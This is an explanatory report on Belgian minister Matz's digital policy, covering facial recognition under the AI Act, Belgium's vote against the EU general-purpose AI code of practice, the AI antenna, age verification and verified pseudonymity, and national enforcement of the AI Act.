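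Matz is responsible for only part of the facial recognition plan. The police come under the interior minister, and criminal investigations also involve the justice minister. In May 2025 Matz told the Chamber's justice committee that she was responsible for general privacy law and would make sure her colleagues' bills took privacy into account, according to D'Haese's (2025) *Note de politique générale*, the report of that debate. She would therefore have to defend the privacy safeguards in a facial recognition law, while her colleagues would have to defend using the technology. She has not distanced herself from the idea, since her privacy policy note for 2026 mentions AI as a modern investigative tool for the police and intelligence services.

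The AI Act leaves limited room for such a law. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people wanted for certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law to use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Searching recorded footage is legal under separate conditions. Belgium could do much of what the parties described, but it could not scan every street camera for people with minor convictions.

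Committee members disagreed about how far the police should go in using AI. Dieter Keuten of Vlaams Belang wanted AI models to analyse all the data the police receive and build profiles of offenders. Stefaan Van Hecke, the Flemish Green, warned that some local forces were already experimenting with predictive policing. In February 2026 Keuten asked for a guarantee that AI would never make decisions in investigations without human review, and for parliamentary oversight of its use. D'Haese (2026), in *Note de politique générale*, records no answer from Matz on either point.

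Her own work concerns access to police data. People who want to know what the police hold on them must go through a supervisory body, the COC, which sometimes sends a formal reply with little information about what it checked. Matz called this unsatisfactory. Following court rulings, she wants the COC to disclose more and people to have a real right of appeal. This would also matter for facial recognition, because someone wrongly identified can hardly contest a match they don't know about.

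### The vote against the EU code of practice

On 31 July 2025 Belgium voted against the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of these models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the code is a voluntary way to show that they comply.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose AI models. A third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few that develop the most advanced ones.

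The Commission and the member states had to endorse the code before companies could rely on it. The states do this through the AI Board, where each has one representative and the Commission's AI Office attends without voting. Belgium's defeat showed that one country cannot block a code alone.

Belgium's objections concerned copyright. EU law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to train AI, unless the rights holder opts out. Belgium wanted a simpler opt-out and guarantees of fair compensation, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns*. It also wanted developers to avoid websites that distribute illegal content, even those with no commercial purpose. The code covers only sites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright repeatedly and on a commercial scale. Belgium acknowledged improvements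 on the original draft but found the text insufficient.

The Commission argued that companies that signed the code would have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that proved compliance in another way, and that companies that didn't sign risked closer supervision. Twenty-six companies had already signed, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused because it thought the code created legal uncertainty.

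Belgium's best argument was about the opt-out, because an individual author cannot keep track of every company that collects training data. Its demand for compensation suited the code less well, because the AI Act does not require developers to pay authors, and a voluntary code that did so would probably have lost signatories. Rejecting the code would not have given authors stronger rights, since the Act's copyright rules apply with or without it.

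The next day, 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board judged the code an adequate way to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Matz said this was "not the end of a process" and that the Commission had accepted it might need to revise the code earlier than the law required. She promised to keep defending journalists, publishers, producers and creators. There is no record of a formal Belgian proposal to revise the code since then.

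There is also no known public statement by Matz on advanced AI, loss of control or AI security.

### AI in government and the wider economy

Matz wants more people and organisations to use AI, with safeguards. In July 2025 federal services signed a charter for its responsible use, and in FPS BOSA's *Highlights of the EU AI Week 2025* she said that 40 organisations supported it. Its principles include transparency and human oversight. The charter is voluntary, so its effect depends mostly on the signatories' goodwill. By February 2026 more than 40 services had signed it, and Matz was looking for a date for the public enterprises to sign too, according to Patrick Prévot's report on that month's digital policy debate.

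Matz told the committee that AI should save civil servants time on repetitive tasks, not replace them. Freilich of the N-VA asked how many posts it could save and suggested leaving some vacancies unfilled. With cuts already under way, ministries will probably use the time AI saves to cover for staff they cannot replace, so saving time is hard to separate from cutting posts.

Jeroen Van Lysebettens, a Flemish Green, asked which uses of AI the government had chosen, whether outside experts had assessed them and how Matz would weigh their energy use. He supported her restrictions on the Chinese system DeepSeek but asked what criteria she applied, since other systems, such as Grok, might also break European rules. In her recorded reply, Matz gave no criteria but said she had told BOSA to take stock of existing projects and set priorities. Nine months earlier, Steven Matheï of the Flemish Christian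 Democrats had asked whether the government had an overview of its AI systems, like the Dutch register of algorithms. BOSA's assignment suggests that the government still lacked a complete overview.

Matz also wants to combine the government's AI Observatory and AI Lab into a centre of excellence, because demand for their help is growing much faster than their resources. This fits with her plans for the Federal Digital Agency.

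Her wider strategy includes updating the national "convergence plan" for AI, which has nine strategic priorities. In FPS BOSA's *European Artificial Intelligence Week 2026* (2026), she presented the plan, the charter and better access to computing power as steps towards digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. For that week in March, BOSA planned a hackathon where 120 people would build AI agents for administrative work, such as preparing public tenders and sending requests to the right department. The agents were to run on local infrastructure, which would let the government keep sensitive data out of foreign clouds.

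In June 2026 Matz welcomed new figures showing that 33.53% of Belgians used generative AI privately in 2025, against an EU average of 25.09%, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium ranks among top 5 in Europe for AI use by businesses*. Among businesses, 34.54% used at least one AI technology, up from 24.71% a year earlier and above the EU average of 19.95%.

Matz said Belgium should understand and master AI and contribute to its development. She called for more expertise, support for talent and better access to European technology, within a framework that protects privacy, prevents bias and does not worsen inequality. The figures support her concern about inequality at least among companies, where more than 76% of large firms used AI, compared with just over 28% of small ones.

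### From an AI factory to an antenna

In 2025 Matz applied for an EU-backed "AI factory" in Belgium, with the support of the regions. An AI factory is a centre with a supercomputer for AI and specialists who help companies and researchers use it. The plan had two connected sites, at Zellik in Flanders and Charleroi in Wallonia, and the research centres Imec and Cenaero were to develop the technology together. It would have cost about €80 million, half of it from the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium applies for European AI factory*. Matz compared the importance of AI to that of the internet 30 years earlier and said Belgium had to "get on board" to keep control of its digital future.

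The Commission rejected the bid but selected Belgium for an "AI antenna". An antenna gives users local support and access to computing power at an AI factory elsewhere, so Belgium does not get the new supercomputer it wanted. Matz told the Chamber in February 2026 that the antenna would be a national access point for companies, public services and researchers, who could use it to train, test and deploy AI. She expected it to open in April.

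For a small company that only needs computing time, an AI factory antenna may work almost as well as an AI factory. But it contributes less to Matz's aim of digital control, because another country runs the machines and Belgian users depend on that country for access.

Van Lysebettens asked why the factory bid had failed when six other countries had succeeded. He wanted the government to learn from the failure before it tried for a "gigafactory", a much larger and more expensive type of site. Matz said she had already answered that question at length in committee. Belgium had not applied for a gigafactory in 2025, but Matz had since asked her staff to study the idea.

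### Age checks and online anonymity

Matz's plans for online accounts have changed. In May 2025 she was considering certified accounts, each linked to a real person or organisation, to combat fake identities, disinformation and fraud. Marie Meunier, a French-speaking Socialist, welcomed the idea but feared that a compulsory digital identity would exclude people with weak digital skills. Matz wanted parliamentary hearings before settling the details.

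By February 2026 Matz favoured "verified pseudonymity". Users could still post under an invented name, but a trusted service would first check their identity, and the authorities could identify them in a criminal case. She argued that it was hard to find the people behind online violence because the platforms often held the necessary information. The same difficulty arises under her 2020 law on intimate images when the person who shared them is anonymous.

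Christoph D'Haese of the N-VA, who also wrote the committee's reports, had serious doubts about linking every account to an identity. He said investigators could already identify suspects through login data, internet addresses and court procedures, and that the plan could amount to mass registration of people who had done nothing wrong. He also thought platforms might block Belgian users rather than build a special system for one country. He supported the rest of her privacy policy, but his objections carry political weight because the N-VA is the largest party in the coalition.

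Matz replied that verified pseudonymity would not lead to mass surveillance or restrict free speech. Her model was itsme, a Belgian identity app that confirms who a user is. She said the app collects only the data it needs and does not pass on personal data.

She wants to use similar technology to enforce a minimum age on social media, where children can currently enter any date of birth. She compared the check to showing an identity card at the door of a nightclub. Some other countries let platforms estimate users' ages themselves. She criticised this approach because it allows the platforms to gather sensitive data on young people. She left the exact age to the committee's recommendations and aimed to put a bill to the government in 2026.

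Keuten feared that age checks would become a general duty to identify oneself online. He also asked how a stricter Belgian rule fitted the coalition's promise not to go beyond EU requirements. Matz answered that the Commission allowed countries to require age checks on social media, and that European data protection authorities considered verification the least intrusive way to establish age. Aouasti, the French-speaking Socialist, wanted to look more closely at how children might get around the system. He added that EU law could make platforms adapt their content to a user's age.

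The nightclub comparison works reasonably well for an age check that tells a platform only whether someone is old enough, although every adult would have to take the check too. It works much less well for verified pseudonymity, because a doorman hands the card back after looking at it, whereas someone would have to keep a lasting record of the real person behind each pseudonym for the police to use later. D'Haese's warning about mass registration is therefore a much stronger objection to the pseudonym plan than to the age check.

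Matz took a stricter view of age checks in shops. Meunier had asked about AI systems that scanned customers' faces in newsagents to stop minors buying tobacco, alcohol or gambling products. Matz considered this disproportionate because a shopkeeper could ask for an identity card. That is a good argument under EU privacy law, which requires companies to process as little personal data as possible. Her appeal to the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation was less convincing, because the ban covers systems that infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, not age. In the same debate, she still listed biometric analysis as a possible method for checking age online.

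### European rules for platforms

Much of the supervision of online platforms takes place outside Belgium. When Meunier asked whether Meta had trained AI on Belgians' personal data without their consent, Matz said the Irish data protection authority was handling the matter. The Belgian authority had published instructions for users who wanted to object. The gaming platform Roblox has its EU base in the Netherlands, so a Dutch regulator was investigating how it protected children. Matz considers European investigations the best way to change how large platforms behave.

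She has been less clear about a proposed EU regulation on child sexual abuse images, which critics call "chat control". Keuten said it would mean scanning every citizen's private messages, and asked for the government's position. Matz replied that the member states had reached an agreement and that EU negotiators were discussing whether to make voluntary detection by platforms permanent. She regretted that they had paid too little attention to the balance between protecting children and protecting privacy, but did not say whether she would accept general scanning.

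On the Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal to simplify EU digital rules, Matz supported less paperwork for companies but ruled out any compromise on fundamental rights. She also criticised the Commission for not assessing the proposal's impact first. Aouasti welcomed these assurances, although he had earlier complained that her policy note treated privacy mainly as a tool for economic growth.

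The coalition agreement also provides for a Belgian digital tax by 2027 if there is no international or European deal. The tax would cover online advertising, sales of user data and digital intermediary services. Matz said it would apply only to very large multinationals. Freilich asked whether the EU should handle it instead.

### Applying the AI Act in Belgium

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act. In May 2025, Matz said the economy ministry was still leading talks about who would do what. On 25 February 2026, Belgium was still choosing its authorities, and Matz planned to send the cabinet a draft law "very soon".

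Under the draft, existing authorities would supervise AI, rather than a new regulator. The telecoms regulator, the IBPT, would give them central support and run a single contact point and a helpdesk. Matz still had to negotiate a cooperation agreement with the regions and communities, though she said talks in the summer of 2025 had confirmed the approach. Using regulators that already know their sectors should save time and money, but a company whose product falls under several of them may get conflicting answers unless the IBPT can coordinate their decisions.

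The Data Protection Authority may also struggle with the extra work. Aouasti pointed out that the governing majority in the Chamber had refused the authority's request for more money while its duties, including those on AI, were growing. Matz does not set that budget, as he acknowledged, but her plans depend on it. She had advised shopkeepers to consult the authority before using AI, and promised that it would assess any system for certifying online accounts.

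Belgium also had until August 2026 to set up a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision for a limited time. Matz inherited a preparatory study that the previous government had commissioned in 2024. By February 2026 the study was complete and the economy ministry was drafting a bill, but several ministers' offices were still discussing the findings. The government also ran an information campaign from October 2025 to January 2026, with a guide to the AI Act for entrepreneurs.
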